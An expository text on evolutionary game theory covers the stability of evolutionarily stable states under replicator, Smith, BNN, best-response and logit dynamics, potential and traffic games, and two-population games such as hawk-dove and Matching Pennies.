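An ESS x* has no other Nash equilibrium close to it. At a Nash equilibrium, no mix of strategies earns more than the average payoff, but at every other state close to x*, the mix x* does. An equilibrium on a line of equilibria is therefore never an ESS.

In a matching game played in pairs, an ESS at which all strategies are in use is the only equilibrium anywhere. Since all strategies earn the same at x*, replacing x* with any other mix x makes no difference to earnings there, so (x − x*)′Ax* = 0. It follows that

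x′F(x) − x*′F(x) = (x − x*)′Ax = (x − x*)′A(x − x*).

The right-hand side is quadratic in the displacement from x*, so scaling the displacement doesn't change its sign. If it is negative close to x*, it is negative at every other state, so x* earns more than the average at those states and none of them can be an equilibrium. H also falls at all these states, so the population converges to x* from every state in which all strategies are in use.

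An interior ESS of such a game is therefore its only equilibrium. A mixed ESS can be one of several equilibria if it leaves some strategy unused, as the duet equilibrium does with the drums.

The argument depends on payoffs being linear in the shares, which they are not when more than two players meet. Bukowski and Miękisz (2018), in *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games*, construct a game in which four players meet, choose between two strategies and always receive the same payoff as one another. If a share x of the population plays the first strategy, that strategy's payoff advantage is

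−(x − 1/4)(x − 1/2)(x − 3/4).

The states x = 1/4 and x = 3/4 are both interior ESSs. The equilibrium at x = 1/2 separates their basins of attraction, so a population that starts at 0.49 converges to 1/4 and one that starts at 0.51 converges to 3/4. A three-player game with two strategies can have one interior ESS and one pure ESS, but not two interior ESSs.

### What regularity adds

A regular ESS is an equilibrium that passes the two checks that accompany Hines's lemma. It is quasistrict, meaning that every unused strategy earns strictly less than those in use, and it meets the derivative condition, meaning that z′Dz is negative for disturbances among the strategies in use. In a pairwise matching game, every ESS meets the derivative condition, so an ESS that is not regular must fail to be quasistrict.

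In each of Sandholm's two small games with a zero eigenvalue, an ESS fails one of these conditions. Where the second strategy earns x_1 − ε and the first always earns 1, the pure equilibrium is an ESS for every ε ≥ 0 but is quasistrict only if ε > 0. To the cubic payoff in the other game he adds a linear term, so that the first strategy earns

(x_2 − 1/2)³ + ε(x_2 − 1/2).

An even split is an ESS for every ε ≥ 0 but meets the derivative condition only if ε > 0.

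A regular ESS is robust to small errors in the payoffs, which an analyst rarely knows exactly. Suppose the true value of ε is −0.01. In the game where the unused strategy ties, the equilibrium moves slightly, to a state where 99 percent play the first strategy. In the game with the cubic payoff, the even split becomes unstable and two new stable equilibria appear, one with 40 percent playing the second strategy and one with 60 percent. An error of 0.01 in the slope therefore moves the predicted state by a tenth of the population. At a regular ESS, small enough errors leave one stable equilibrium close to the original.

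Sandholm proved that every regular ESS is also locally stable under several families of adjustment rule. He left open whether this holds for every ESS.

*A system-centered probabilistic formalism linking multiple equilibria and biodiversity* (2026) treats every ESS as asymptotically stable, but defines asymptotic stability by eigenvalues with negative real parts. An ESS that is not regular can fail to meet that definition.

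### A stable equilibrium that is not an ESS

The centre of Zeeman's game is linearly stable, but comparing payoffs near it showed that it is not an ESS. A quicker proof is that an interior ESS must be a game's only equilibrium, and this game has two others.

The relative entropy of the centre, H, shows how the centre can be stable without being an ESS. If the population moves to (0.36, 0.32, 0.32), H is about 0.0016. According to the linearized dynamic, H nearly doubles over the next 1.2 units of time and drops below its starting value after about 2.9. The population moves further from the centre before spiralling in toward it. H cannot rise near an ESS, but asymptotic stability allows it to rise as long as the population stays near the equilibrium and eventually returns to it.

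With two strategies, the replicator dynamic cannot spiral, and a state is an ESS exactly when it is asymptotically stable. Bukowski and Miękisz prove that the two conditions are also equivalent, for any number of strategies, in games where all the players who meet receive the same payoff. Zeeman's centre is therefore possible only because the game has three strategies and the players' interests differ.

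### Potential games

Common payoffs are one case of a wider class. A game is a potential game if there is a function f of the population state, called the potential, whose slope in the direction from strategy i to strategy j equals F_j − F_i. Moving a few players to a better strategy then always raises f. In a matching game with common payoffs, f is half the average payoff. For the musicians,

f = 2x_P x_V + x_D².

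Its value is 1 where everyone drums, 1/2 at the duet equilibrium and 1/3 where the instruments are equally common.

Some games, such as Rock-Paper-Scissors, have no potential. Paper earns more than rock at every state where only those two are in use, so a potential f would have to rise from all-rock to all-paper. For the same reason, it would have to rise from all-paper to all-scissors and from all-scissors back to all-rock, which is impossible.

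Under the replicator dynamic, f changes at the rate

df/dt = Σ_i F_i x_i (F_i − F̄) = Σ_i x_i (F_i − F̄)²,

which is the variance of payoffs in the population. It is positive unless all strategies in use earn the same. More generally, f rises under any dynamic with positive correlation whenever the population is moving.

This gives a second test for stability. Sandholm considers dynamics that satisfy positive correlation and are at rest only at Nash equilibria. Under these, an equilibrium is asymptotically stable exactly when it is a local maximum of f with no other equilibria nearby. A population close to such a maximum can't move downhill, so it stays nearby and climbs until it reaches the equilibrium, the only nearby state where it can rest. Conversely, if an equilibrium is asymptotically stable, any nearby population climbs until it reaches the equilibrium, so f must be lower at every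 other nearby state. The same result holds for a connected set of equilibria.

The replicator dynamic can also rest at states that are not equilibria, so the result holds for it if the local maximum has no other rest points nearby.

The musicians' duet equilibrium is a local maximum of f, although f is higher where everyone drums. The three-way equilibrium is unstable because it is not a local maximum. From there, f falls if pianists become violinists but rises if pianists and violinists both take up the drums.

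The duet equilibrium passes both tests, which is no coincidence. Milchtaich (2023), in *Rooted Potential and Static Stability in Games*, defines a substitute for the potential that exists in every game. Suppose two matched players switch from x* to y one after the other, and add up their gains. The first to switch faces an opponent at x*, and the other faces one at y, so the sum is

(y − x*)′Ax* + (y − x*)′Ay = 2(y − x*)′Am,

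where m is the midpoint between x* and y. If the sum is negative for every y close to x*, then x* earns more than y at every such midpoint, which is the ESS condition. With common payoffs, the sum is twice the change in f, so an ESS is a strict local maximum of f.

### Two routes to work

Traffic gives a potential game in which players' interests conflict. In an example of Sandholm's, drivers choose between two routes across a river. Each route consists of an expressway, which takes 4 + 20u when a share u of the drivers use it, and a narrow bridge, which takes 2 + 30u². A driver's payoff is minus his driving time. On route 1,

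F_1 = −(6 + 20x_1 + 30x_1²),

and F_2 has the same form with x_2.

The potential of a traffic network is minus the total driving time that would result if drivers entered one at a time and each met only the traffic already on the road. Here it is

f = −(6x_1 + 10x_1² + 10x_1³) − (6x_2 + 10x_2² + 10x_2³) = −13.5 − 50(x_1 − 1/2)².

| Share on route 1 | Time on route 1 | Time on route 2 | Average time | Potential |
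| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 23.5 | 23.5 | 23.5 | −13.5 |
| 0.6 | 28.8 | 18.8 | 24.8 | −14.0 |
| 0.8 | 41.2 | 11.2 | 35.2 | −18.0 |
| 1 | 56.0 | 6.0 | 56.0 | −26.0 |

The potential has its only maximum at the even split, which is also the only equilibrium. If 60 percent of drivers take route 1, the potential rises at a rate of 0.6 · 0.4 · 10² = 24 under the replicator dynamic, and the population returns to the even split. If everyone takes route 1, there is no one on route 2 to imitate, so they all stay, although route 1 takes 56 and route 2 would take 6. A single driver on route 2 is enough to start the return to the even split.

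The equilibrium that maximizes the potential need not be the best one for drivers. Sandholm also describes two parallel roads, one of which always takes time 1 while the other takes x_2, the share of drivers on it. The potential, −x_1 − x_2²/2, is highest when everyone takes the congestible road, which gives an average time of 1. An even split would lower the average to 3/4, but drivers on the slower road would switch, and the population would drift back to the equilibrium. The two roads are equally fast there, so the return would be slow and the equilibrium, though an ESS, is not a regular one.

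## Does the verdict depend on the adjustment rule?

Every regular ESS is linearly stable under the replicator dynamic, but an analyst rarely knows whether people follow that rule or another. A regular ESS is also locally stable under the other standard rules. For some other mixed equilibria, including the centre of Zeeman's game, stability depends on the rule.

### Five families of rules

Sandholm derives each dynamic from its switch rates. The switch rate ρ_ij is the rate at which someone who plays strategy i changes to strategy j. Counting arrivals and departures gives

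dx_i/dt = Σ_j x_j ρ_ji − x_i Σ_j ρ_ij.

In the table, [d]₊ stands for d if d is positive and for 0 otherwise.

| Family | What a person does when revising | Best-known member | Its switch rate ρ_ij |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitative | Meets someone and considers copying him | Replicator | x_j [F_j − F_i]₊ |
| Pairwise comparison | Picks a strategy and compares it with his own | Smith | [F_j − F_i]₊ |
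| Excess payoff | Picks a strategy and compares it with the average | Brown–von Neumann–Nash (BNN) | [F_j − F̄]₊ |
| Best response | Takes the strategy that pays most | Best response | 1 if j is best, otherwise 0 |
| Smoothed best response | Usually takes a strategy that pays well | Logit | e^(F_j/η) / Σ_k e^(F_k/η) |

In the logit rule, η is the noise level. When η is small, nearly everyone who revises picks the best strategy, and when it is large, people choose almost at random. The Smith and BNN dynamics are the simplest members of their families. Other members replace [d]₊ with another function that is positive for gains and zero otherwise.

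Two of these rules, the best response and BNN dynamics, are older than evolutionary game theory. Hofbauer (2000), in *From Nash and Brown to Maynard Smith*, traces them to George Brown, who worked on computing equilibria of zero-sum games around 1950. Hofbauer also matches these two dynamics, and the more recent smoothed best response dynamic, to Nash's three proofs that equilibria exist. Each proof uses a map from population states to population states, and the corresponding dynamic moves the population toward the state the map sends it to.

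Only the imitative rules contain the factor x_j, so only they keep people from taking up a strategy that nobody uses. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperators is at rest under the replicator dynamic, but under the Smith, BNN and best response dynamics, defection starts to spread from zero at a rate of 1.

In the coordination game with 60 percent on the first strategy, all five rules reduce that share. It falls at a rate of 0.048 under the replicator dynamic, 0.072 under BNN, 0.12 under Smith, 0.48 under logit with η = 0.1 and 0.6 under best response. With three or more strategies, the rules can also move the population in different directions.

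### Imitative dynamics behave alike near an equilibrium

An imitative dynamic has the form dx_i/dt = x_i G_i(x), where the growth rates G_i rank the strategies in the same order as their payoffs. Ross Cressman proved in his 1997 paper *Local stability of smooth selection dynamics for normal form games* that the linearization of any smooth imitative dynamic at an interior equilibrium is the replicator dynamic's linearization multiplied by a number c ≥ 0.

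This is surprising, because the growth rates could be complicated functions of the payoffs. The reason is that two strategies grow equally fast exactly when they pay the same. The difference G_1 − G_2 is therefore zero at the same states as F_1 − F_2 and has the same sign elsewhere, so to first order it must be a multiple of F_1 − F_2. Call the multiple c_12, and define c_23 and c_13 in the same way. Since F_1 − F_3 is the sum of F_1 − F_2 and F_2 − F_3,

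c_13 [(F_1 − F_2) + (F_2 − F_3)] = c_12 (F_1 − F_2) + c_23 (F_2 − F_3).

If the two payoff differences can vary independently near the equilibrium, this is possible only when all three multiples are equal. The same argument works for any number of strategies.

For example, suppose the growth rate of each strategy is f(F_i) minus the population average of f, where f is an increasing function. Then c is the slope of f at the equilibrium payoff. At the centre of Zeeman's game all strategies earn 2/3, so if f(F) = e^F, c is about 1.95. The population spirals in almost twice as fast as under the replicator dynamic, but each full turn still reduces the displacement to about 1 percent of its previous size, because c multiplies the real and imaginary parts of the eigenvalues equally.

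The conclusion about stability requires c to be positive. With f(F) = F³ and an equilibrium payoff of zero, c is zero, so the linearized dynamic doesn't move and can't be used to determine stability. Cressman's theorem excludes these degenerate cases, and Sandholm does so by assuming that neither the imitative dynamic nor the replicator dynamic has an eigenvalue with zero real part at the equilibrium. The equilibrium is then linearly stable under one exactly when it is linearly stable under the other.

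If some strategies are unused at the equilibrium, the argument applies to the strategies in use. Each unused strategy j adds the eigenvalue G_j, which is negative whenever j has a strictly lower payoff than the strategies in use. Every regular ESS is therefore stable under every nondegenerate imitative dynamic.

The agreement holds only near the equilibrium. In a pairwise matching game, the replicator dynamic converges to an interior ESS from every state in which all strategies are in use. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that for every f that is not convex, there is a game with an interior ESS to which the corresponding imitative dynamic does not converge from some of these states.

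### Lyapunov functions for the other rules

Linearization doesn't work for the Smith, BNN and best response dynamics, because their switch rates have kinks or jumps where payoffs are equal, as they are at a mixed equilibrium. Sandholm proved in 2010 that a regular ESS is nevertheless asymptotically stable under the best response dynamic and under broad classes of pairwise comparison and excess payoff dynamics. In these classes, the switch rate to strategy j depends only on j and on the payoff gain from j, which is measured against the person's current strategy in pairwise comparison dynamics and against the average payoff in excess payoff dynamics.

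The proof starts from stable games, which Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, define by a condition equivalent to z′Dz ≤ 0 for every disturbance z at every state, so that people who switch never make the strategies they join relatively better. If z′Dz is always negative for nonzero z, the game has a single equilibrium, and Hofbauer and Sandholm found a Lyapunov function for each of the three kinds of rule:

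- best response: the highest payoff minus the average payoff, M = max_i F_i − F̄;
- BNN: half the sum of the squared positive excess payoffs, ½ Σ_j [F_j − F̄]₊²;
- Smith: half the squared gains available to each person, Ψ = ½ Σ_i Σ_j x_i [F_j − F_i]₊².

The calculation is shortest for best response. While strategy b is the only best one, the population moves straight toward the state e_b where everyone plays it, so dx/dt = e_b − x. Write z for this direction. Then M = z′F, and differentiating gives

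dM/dt = −M + z′Dz.

The first term arises because people move to the best strategy, and the second because payoffs change as they move. In a stable game the second term is never positive, so M shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t). Hofbauer shows that with an interior ESS in a matching game, the population reaches the equilibrium in finite time. Under the replicator dynamic, the population keeps getting closer to the equilibrium but never reaches it.

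Zusai (2018), in *Gains in evolutionary dynamics*, gives these functions an economic meaning. Suppose switching has a random cost, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a person who considers one alternative switches if the gain exceeds the cost. If the gain is 0.4, he switches with probability 0.4, so the rule is the Smith dynamic up to a change of speed. His expected gain net of the cost is 0.4²/2 = 0.08, which is the corresponding term in Ψ. The Lyapunov function therefore adds up the gains people can still expect from revising. Each switch uses up some of these gains, and in a stable game the resulting payoff changes don't replenish them.

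### Why unused strategies need a weight

Near an interior regular ESS, the game resembles a stable game, so the same Lyapunov functions prove local stability. If a regular ESS leaves some strategies unused, z′Dz is guaranteed to be negative only for disturbances among the strategies in use. The original Lyapunov function may therefore rise when a few people play the unused strategies.

The musicians' game has an example. Suppose that a share d of the population drums and the rest divide equally between piano and violin. Pianists and violinists earn 1 − d and drummers earn 2d, so each drummer would gain 1 − 3d by switching to either instrument, and

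Ψ = d(1 − 3d)².

Under the Smith dynamic, drummers switch to other strategies whenever d is below 1/3, and the population approaches the duet equilibrium. But as d falls from 0.2 to 0.11, Ψ rises from 0.032 to 0.049. Drumming has a lower payoff when there are fewer drummers, so the remaining drummers have more to gain from switching.

Sandholm adds C·u to each function, where C is a positive constant and u is the share of people who play strategies unused at the equilibrium. Here u equals d. Ψ + Cd falls steadily along this path if C is at least 1/3, but with C = 0.2 it rises for a while, for example from 0.063 at d = 0.3 to 0.072 at d = 0.2.

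The general proof uses two estimates that hold near a regular ESS. For the Smith dynamic, the original function rises at a rate of at most Ku, and u falls at a rate of at least Nu, for some positive constants K and N. Any C of at least K/N therefore makes Cu fall fast enough to cancel the possible rise. Under an excess payoff dynamic, people switch less and less as the population nears equilibrium, so no fixed N exists. But both estimates then contain the total switching rate as a factor, so a large enough C still works.

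Asymptotic stability doesn't imply a fast return to equilibrium. The table gives how long the share of drummers takes to fall by a factor of ten, with the other players still divided equally.

| Rule | From 10% to 1% | From 1% to 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replicator | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Smith | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Best response | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| BNN | 49 | 450 |

The units of time are arbitrary, so only the comparison between the two columns matters. Under BNN, people switch at a rate equal to the sum of the positive excess payoffs. A drummer near the duet equilibrium would gain almost 1 by switching, but pianists and violinists earn only slightly more than the average when there are few drummers, so each drummer becomes less likely to switch as drummers become rarer. The duet equilibrium is stable under all four rules, but under BNN a population could still have a noticeable number of drummers long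 after a disturbance.

### Noise and the replicator eigenvalues

The logit dynamic is smooth, so linearization works. Its rest points are logit equilibria, where each strategy's share equals the probability that a revising player will choose it. These usually differ slightly from Nash equilibria when η is small.

The derivative of the logit choice probabilities with respect to payoffs is Q/η, where Q is the matrix from Hines's lemma. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to the population state is QD/η. People also leave their current strategies at a rate of 1, so the linearized dynamic is

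dz/dt = (QD/η − I) z,

where I is the identity matrix. At an interior equilibrium, QD is the matrix of the replicator dynamic. Each replicator eigenvalue λ therefore becomes λ/η − 1, with QD computed at the logit equilibrium.

If every λ has a negative real part, the logit equilibrium is stable at any noise level η. If some λ has a positive real part, it is stable only when η is larger than that real part. For example, in Rock-Paper-Scissors where a win is worth 1 and a loss −2, the centre is both a Nash equilibrium and a logit equilibrium at every η, and the real part of λ is 1/6. The centre is unstable at η = 0.1, where the logit eigenvalues have real part 0.67, and stable at η = 0.25, where they have real part −0.33.

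Noise moves the rest points, so it doesn't necessarily make an unstable Nash equilibrium stable. In the coordination game, the logit equilibrium near x_1 = 2/3 stays unstable as the noise level η rises, until at η ≈ 0.32 it meets the one near x_1 = 1 and both disappear. Only the equilibrium where most people play the second strategy remains. A strict equilibrium can therefore have no counterpart under a noisy enough rule, even though it is stable under the replicator dynamic.

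*Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics* (2026) has a related result for rules in which people respond to a running record of payoffs. As long as Nash equilibria remain rest points, the form of these rules limits what they can stabilize. If the record fades over time, the rule can achieve local stability in any game with smooth payoffs, but at a logit equilibrium instead of a Nash equilibrium. When the record gains payoffs at rate k and fades at rate a, the eigenvalues are kλ − a, so stability requires the real part of λ to be below a/k. Since a/k is the noise level of the logit equilibrium, this is the same condition as for the logit dynamic.

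### Equilibria on which the rules disagree

For an interior equilibrium, the sign of z′Dz shows when the choice of rule could matter. The table compares the centres of four three-strategy games.

| Centre of | z′Dz | Replicator | Smith | BNN | Best response | Logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock-Paper-Scissors, win 2, loss 1 | Negative | Stable | Stable | Stable | Stable | Stable |
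| Ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors | Zero | Closed loops | Stable | Stable | Stable | Stable |
| Rock-Paper-Scissors, win 1, loss 2 | Positive | Unstable | Unstable | Unstable | Unstable | Unstable if η < 1/6 |
| Zeeman's game | Both signs | Stable | Stable | Stable | Unstable | Stable |

In ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors, only the replicator dynamic fails to return to the centre. Zusai attributes this to imitation. When a strategy becomes too common, its payoff falls, which should drive people away. But people who imitate are also more likely to meet someone who plays it, and this partly offsets the payoff effect.

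Zeeman's centre is stable under the replicator dynamic but isn't an ESS, so Sandholm's theorem doesn't apply. If a small disturbance moves the population to (0.34, 0.33, 0.33), the three strategies earn 0.66, 0.63 and 0.65. Under the best response dynamic, everyone who revises chooses the first strategy, and the population moves straight toward the state where everyone plays it. The first strategy earns more than the others at both ends of this line, and payoffs are linear, so it remains the best choice along the whole line and the population ends at the strict equilibrium. Any smaller disturbance in the same direction has the same effect, so the centre is unstable under this dynamic.

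The centre passes the local stability test under the Smith dynamic. All shares are equal at the centre, so to first order, shares near it move in the same direction as under the replicator dynamic, but three times as fast. The BNN dynamic has a kink at the centre, but tracing its paths through the regions where different strategies earn more than the average shows that they all lead back there.

The logit eigenvalues at Zeeman's centre have real part −1/(3η) − 1, so the centre is stable at every positive noise level η. This seems to conflict with the result for best response, which the logit dynamic approaches as η falls. But the logit dynamic returns to the centre only from a neighborhood that becomes very small as η falls. At η = 0.01, if the population starts at (0.36, 0.32, 0.32), about 98 percent of those who revise choose the first strategy, and the population moves to the other equilibrium.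 An analyst who looked only at the eigenvalues would miss this and call the centre very stable.

Hofbauer proved a partial converse. If an interior equilibrium of a matching game has stable counterparts under every admissible smoothing of the best response, z′Dz can't be positive for any disturbance z, so the equilibrium is almost an ESS. At Zeeman's centre, z′Dz is positive for some disturbance, so some smoothing other than the logit rule must make the centre unstable when noise is low.

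Zusai proves a similar result for the rules that switching costs and limited choice can explain, including best response and pairwise comparison. These rules can give different verdicts on an isolated interior equilibrium only if z′Dz is positive for some disturbances and negative for others. Such equilibria are not rare. In a family of games in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, an equilibrium stops being an ESS when a payoff parameter passes 3.5 but remains stable under the replicator dynamic until the parameter reaches 6.5.

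### Friedman's doubt

In 1991 Friedman suggested that economists shouldn't treat the ESS condition as a general guarantee of local stability. He was right about the adjustment rules he had in mind, where an analyst knows only that better strategies tend to gain players.

In Rock-Paper-Scissors with a win of 2 and a loss of 1, the centre is a regular ESS. Away from the centre, the payoffs point almost along a circle around it, only about 11 degrees inward. If the population always moves 20 degrees to the outer side of the payoffs, the correlation between movement and payoffs is the cosine of 20 degrees, or 0.94, so strong positive correlation holds. But the population then moves about 9 degrees outward and spirals away from the centre.

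Hofbauer and Sigmund add that for every matching game with a unique equilibrium, one can construct a rule with positive correlation that leads to the equilibrium from every state. An analyst who could choose any rule with positive correlation could therefore make the centre of Rock-Paper-Scissors stable or unstable.

Sandholm answers Friedman by requiring more of the rule. Movement must be correlated with payoffs in the population as a whole, and it must also result from individuals comparing payoffs in one of the specified ways, which excludes the sideways drift in the example. Hofbauer and Sandholm call the relevant property integrability. Roughly, the rate at which people move to one strategy must not carry systematic information about how well the other strategies are doing.

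They construct a rule without this property. Under it, people choose rock less often when scissors, which rock beats, has a high payoff, and likewise for paper and scissors. The rule satisfies positive correlation, but in Rock-Paper-Scissors with wins larger than losses it can make the population cycle forever at some distance from the centre. Very close to the centre the rule is almost the same as BNN, so the centre is still locally stable, but a population that starts too far away doesn't reach it.

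Whether real people satisfy integrability is an empirical question. Zusai considers integrability hard to justify in economic terms and prefers to assume that each person chooses optimally given hidden costs and limits on the available strategies. This assumption also excludes the known counterexamples. Sampling rules are not in the families covered by Sandholm's theorem, and some of them make even a strict equilibrium unstable.

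### Beyond regular ESSs and pure rules

Sandholm left open whether his theorem extends to every ESS. It does in games with two strategies. Hofbauer reports that in matching games, every ESS, regular or not, is also stable under the best response dynamic. The known result for BNN needs an additional regularity assumption when the ESS has unused strategies.

Zusai seems to have the most general extension. He calls an equilibrium a weak regular ESS if every unused strategy has a strictly lower payoff than those in use and z′Dz ≤ 0 for every disturbance z among the strategies in use. An isolated equilibrium of this kind is stable under every rule his approach covers. The case where an unused strategy has the same payoff as those in use is harder, and nobody appears to have settled it for all games.

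In Sandholm's two-strategy game with a tie, the pull toward equilibrium is weak. The share of the second strategy, x_2, falls at a rate of x_2² under the Smith dynamic and x_2³ under BNN, so falling from 0.1 to 0.01 takes 90 units of time under Smith and 4,950 under BNN. With more strategies, other movements in the population could more easily overwhelm such a weak pull.

People may also imitate at some times and evaluate strategies directly at others. Sandholm shows that adding even a small amount of pairwise comparison to an imitative dynamic removes every rest point that isn't a Nash equilibrium, so a population of cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma would no longer be at rest. But stability under each of two rules doesn't in general imply stability under a mixture of them, because a Lyapunov function for one rule may rise under the other.

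*Learning in Large Populations With Anticipatory Payoffs* (2026) avoids this problem by using a Lyapunov function that depends only on how payoffs respond to behavior. Where a suitable function exists, play converges from every starting point under all the hybrid rules that the paper considers, however large their imitative part, so the analyst needn't know which of them people follow. The potential function plays the same role in potential games, where it rises under every rule with positive correlation. Both results hold across rules because they impose a condition on payoffs across the whole game, which is much more than a regular ESS requires.

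## What changes when the players come from different populations?

The dynamics so far describe a single population whose members play against one another. In many economic settings, people play against members of another group, as buyers do with sellers. A buyer still learns by copying other buyers, but his payoff depends on what the sellers do. With two populations, every mixed equilibrium fails the stability test under the replicator dynamic, including some that pass it in a single population.

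### The replicator dynamic with two populations

Let x list the shares of the buyers' strategies and y the shares of the sellers' strategies. When a buyer using strategy i meets a seller using strategy j, the buyer earns a_ij and the seller earns b_ij. The average payoffs to each strategy are therefore

F_i = Σ_j a_ij y_j for buyers and G_j = Σ_i b_ij x_i for sellers.

Each strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average in its own population:

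dx_i/dt = x_i (F_i − F̄) and dy_j/dt = y_j (G_j − Ḡ).

The state is now the pair (x, y), and a tangent direction is a change that sums to zero within each population. With n strategies for buyers and m for sellers, there are n + m − 2 eigenvalues for tangent directions and one transverse eigenvalue for each population.

Strict equilibria remain stable, because their eigenvalues are again minus the deviators' losses.

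### Hawks and doves

In the hawk-dove game, two animals or people compete for a resource worth 2. A hawk fights for it and a dove gives way. If two hawks meet, each is equally likely to win 2 or lose 4, so each earns (2 − 4)/2 = −1 on average. If a hawk meets a dove, the hawk earns 2 and the dove earns 0. Two doves share the resource and earn 1 each.

Suppose first that everyone belongs to one population with a share s of hawks. A hawk earns 2 − 3s on average and a dove earns 1 − s. The hawk's advantage is 1 − 2s, and the replicator dynamic is

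ds/dt = s(1 − s)(1 − 2s).

The only equilibrium is s = 1/2, where the eigenvalue is −1/2. If there are too many hawks, they meet one another more often and earn less than doves, so their share falls. A small disturbance shrinks by half in about 1.4 units of time.

Now suppose that row players only ever meet column players, and let s_1 and s_2 be the shares of hawks in the two populations. A row player's advantage from playing hawk depends only on s_2, and a column player's only on s_1:

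- ds_1/dt = s_1(1 − s_1)(1 − 2s_2),
- ds_2/dt = s_2(1 − s_2)(1 − 2s_1).

Everyone is still indifferent when both shares are 1/2. Near this state, small deviations z_1 and z_2 follow dz_1/dt = −z_2/2 and dz_2/dt = −z_1/2, so the eigenvalues are +1/2 and −1/2. The state is therefore a saddle, where some deviations shrink and others grow.

| Hawks among row players, column players | Eigenvalues | Result |
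| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2, 1/2 | +1/2, −1/2 | Unstable equilibrium |
| 1, 0 | −1, −1 | Stable equilibrium |
| 0, 1 | −1, −1 | Stable equilibrium |
| 0, 0 | +1, +1 | Not an equilibrium |
| 1, 1 | +1, +1 | Not an equilibrium |

The negative eigenvalue at the mixed state corresponds to disturbances that change both populations equally. If s_1 = s_2, the two shares stay equal and follow the one-population equation back to 1/2. The positive eigenvalue corresponds to disturbances that make one population more hawkish and the other less. Extra hawks among the row players don't meet one another, so they don't directly reduce each other's payoffs. They make fighting less attractive to column players, more of whom become doves, which raises the payoff from fighting for row players. If the populations start at 51 and 49 percent hawks, they reach 99 and 1 percent after about 11 units of time.

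At the mixed state, everyone earns 1/2. Because that state is unstable, the populations move to a stable state, where the average payoff doubles to 1 but one side earns 2 and the other 0.

### Why only strict equilibria are asymptotically stable

The hawk-dove result generalizes to games in which payoffs in each population do not depend on the mix of strategies in that same population. In these games, a state is asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamic exactly when it is a strict equilibrium (Bauer, Broom and Alonso, 2019, *The stabilisation of equilibria in evolutionary game dynamics through mutation*).

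Reinhard Selten proved the static counterpart in 1980, with ESS in place of asymptotic stability. At an equilibrium that isn't strict, people in some population have an alternative that has the same payoff as what they do now. Suppose some of them switch to it. Their payoffs depend only on the other population, which hasn't changed, so however many switch, they get the same payoff as the rest of their own population. The original mix therefore does no better than the new one, and the ESS condition fails.

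Selten's result also applies to one population if people know which role they are in. Suppose chance makes one of two players the row player, and a strategy specifies what to do in each role. If everyone plays hawk as the row player and dove as the column player, each earns 1 on average. A player who instead always played hawk or always played dove would earn 1/2, and one who followed the opposite rule would earn 0, so this is a strict equilibrium. Hofbauer and Sigmund explain that every ESS of such a game corresponds to a strict equilibrium of the game with two populations. People who can base their choices on their roles can therefore coordinate as two populations do.

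Selten's argument doesn't establish that mixed equilibria are dynamically unstable, since a state can be asymptotically stable without being an ESS, like the centre of Zeeman's game. The dynamic result uses a different argument, about volume. In the hawk-dove game, replace each share by its log odds, u_i = log(s_i / (1 − s_i)). The dynamic becomes

du_1/dt = 1 − 2s_2 and du_2/dt = 1 − 2s_1.

The rate at which u_1 changes doesn't depend on u_1, and the rate at which u_2 changes doesn't depend on u_2. By Liouville's formula, the area of a moving set of states changes at a rate equal to the integral, over the set, of

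∂(du_1/dt)/∂u_1 + ∂(du_2/dt)/∂u_2.

Both terms are zero, so the area never changes. The mixed equilibrium therefore cannot be asymptotically stable, because a small disc of states around it would then have to shrink to a point. Near the hawk-dove saddle, the dynamic stretches the disc by a factor of e^(t/2) in one direction and squeezes it by a factor of e^(−t/2) in the other.

With more strategies, the same argument applies to the variables log(x_i / x_n), which change at the rate F_i − F_n, so no equilibrium at which all strategies are in use is asymptotically stable. If some strategies are unused, the argument applies to the game restricted to those in use. If an equilibrium is pure but not strict, some population has an unused strategy with the same payoff as the one it uses. Every mixture of these two strategies is a rest point, so the equilibrium is not asymptotically stable.

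The argument does not apply to strict equilibria, because the log odds are infinite there. A population approaching such an equilibrium moves ever further out in the new coordinates, and a set of states can move outward in this way without losing any area.

Eigenvalues alone give part of the result. At an equilibrium where all strategies are in use, they sum to zero, so either one has a positive real part, which makes the equilibrium unstable, or all the real parts are zero. The second case requires the volume argument. Matching Pennies is an example. One player wins 1 if two coins match and loses 1 if they don't, and the other player's payoffs are the reverse. The eigenvalues at the mixed equilibrium are ±i, and the product s_1(1 − s_1)s_2(1 − s_2) never changes, so play circles the equilibrium in closed loops. Matching Pennies has no strict equilibrium, so it has no asymptotically stable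 state.

### Which instabilities depend on the rule

Other rules can make the mixed equilibrium of Matching Pennies stable. Under the best response dynamic, the payoff changes that the two populations cause for each other cancel because the game is zero-sum. As a result, the gap between the highest and the average payoff, summed over both populations, again shrinks like e^(−t), and play converges to the equilibrium.

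Even a small change to the replicator dynamic can make mixed states attracting. Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2012), in *Higher order game dynamics*, point out that this can happen in games with two strategies per player under John Maynard Smith's version, which divides each excess payoff by the population's average payoff. A population then adjusts faster when its average payoff is low, so its speed depends on its own mix and the volume argument no longer applies. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that this version arises when imitators observe many people instead of one, and that observing two is enough to stabilize the equilibrium of games like Matching Pennies.

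Bauer and colleagues add mutation, so that people also switch to a random strategy at a rate M, with both strategies equally likely. The eigenvalues in Matching Pennies become −M ± i, so any positive M makes the equilibrium stable. But in the hawk-dove game, the positive eigenvalue becomes 1/2 − M, so the mixed equilibrium stays unstable when mutation is rare. Bauer and colleagues prove that rare mutation can't stabilize any equilibrium where all strategies are in use and the eigenvalues have nonzero real parts.

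The hawk-dove mixture is also unstable under any other rule by which the better strategy gains players. If one side has more than half hawks and the other less than half, hawks earn more on the first side and doves earn more on the second, so such a rule moves the two sides further apart.

### When people also affect their own population

The assumption that people don't affect the payoffs of others in their own population always holds when people are randomly matched only with members of other populations. Sandholm gives traffic as a case where it fails. If each population consists of drivers with the same origin and destination, a driver's delay depends on drivers in his own population as well as those in others.

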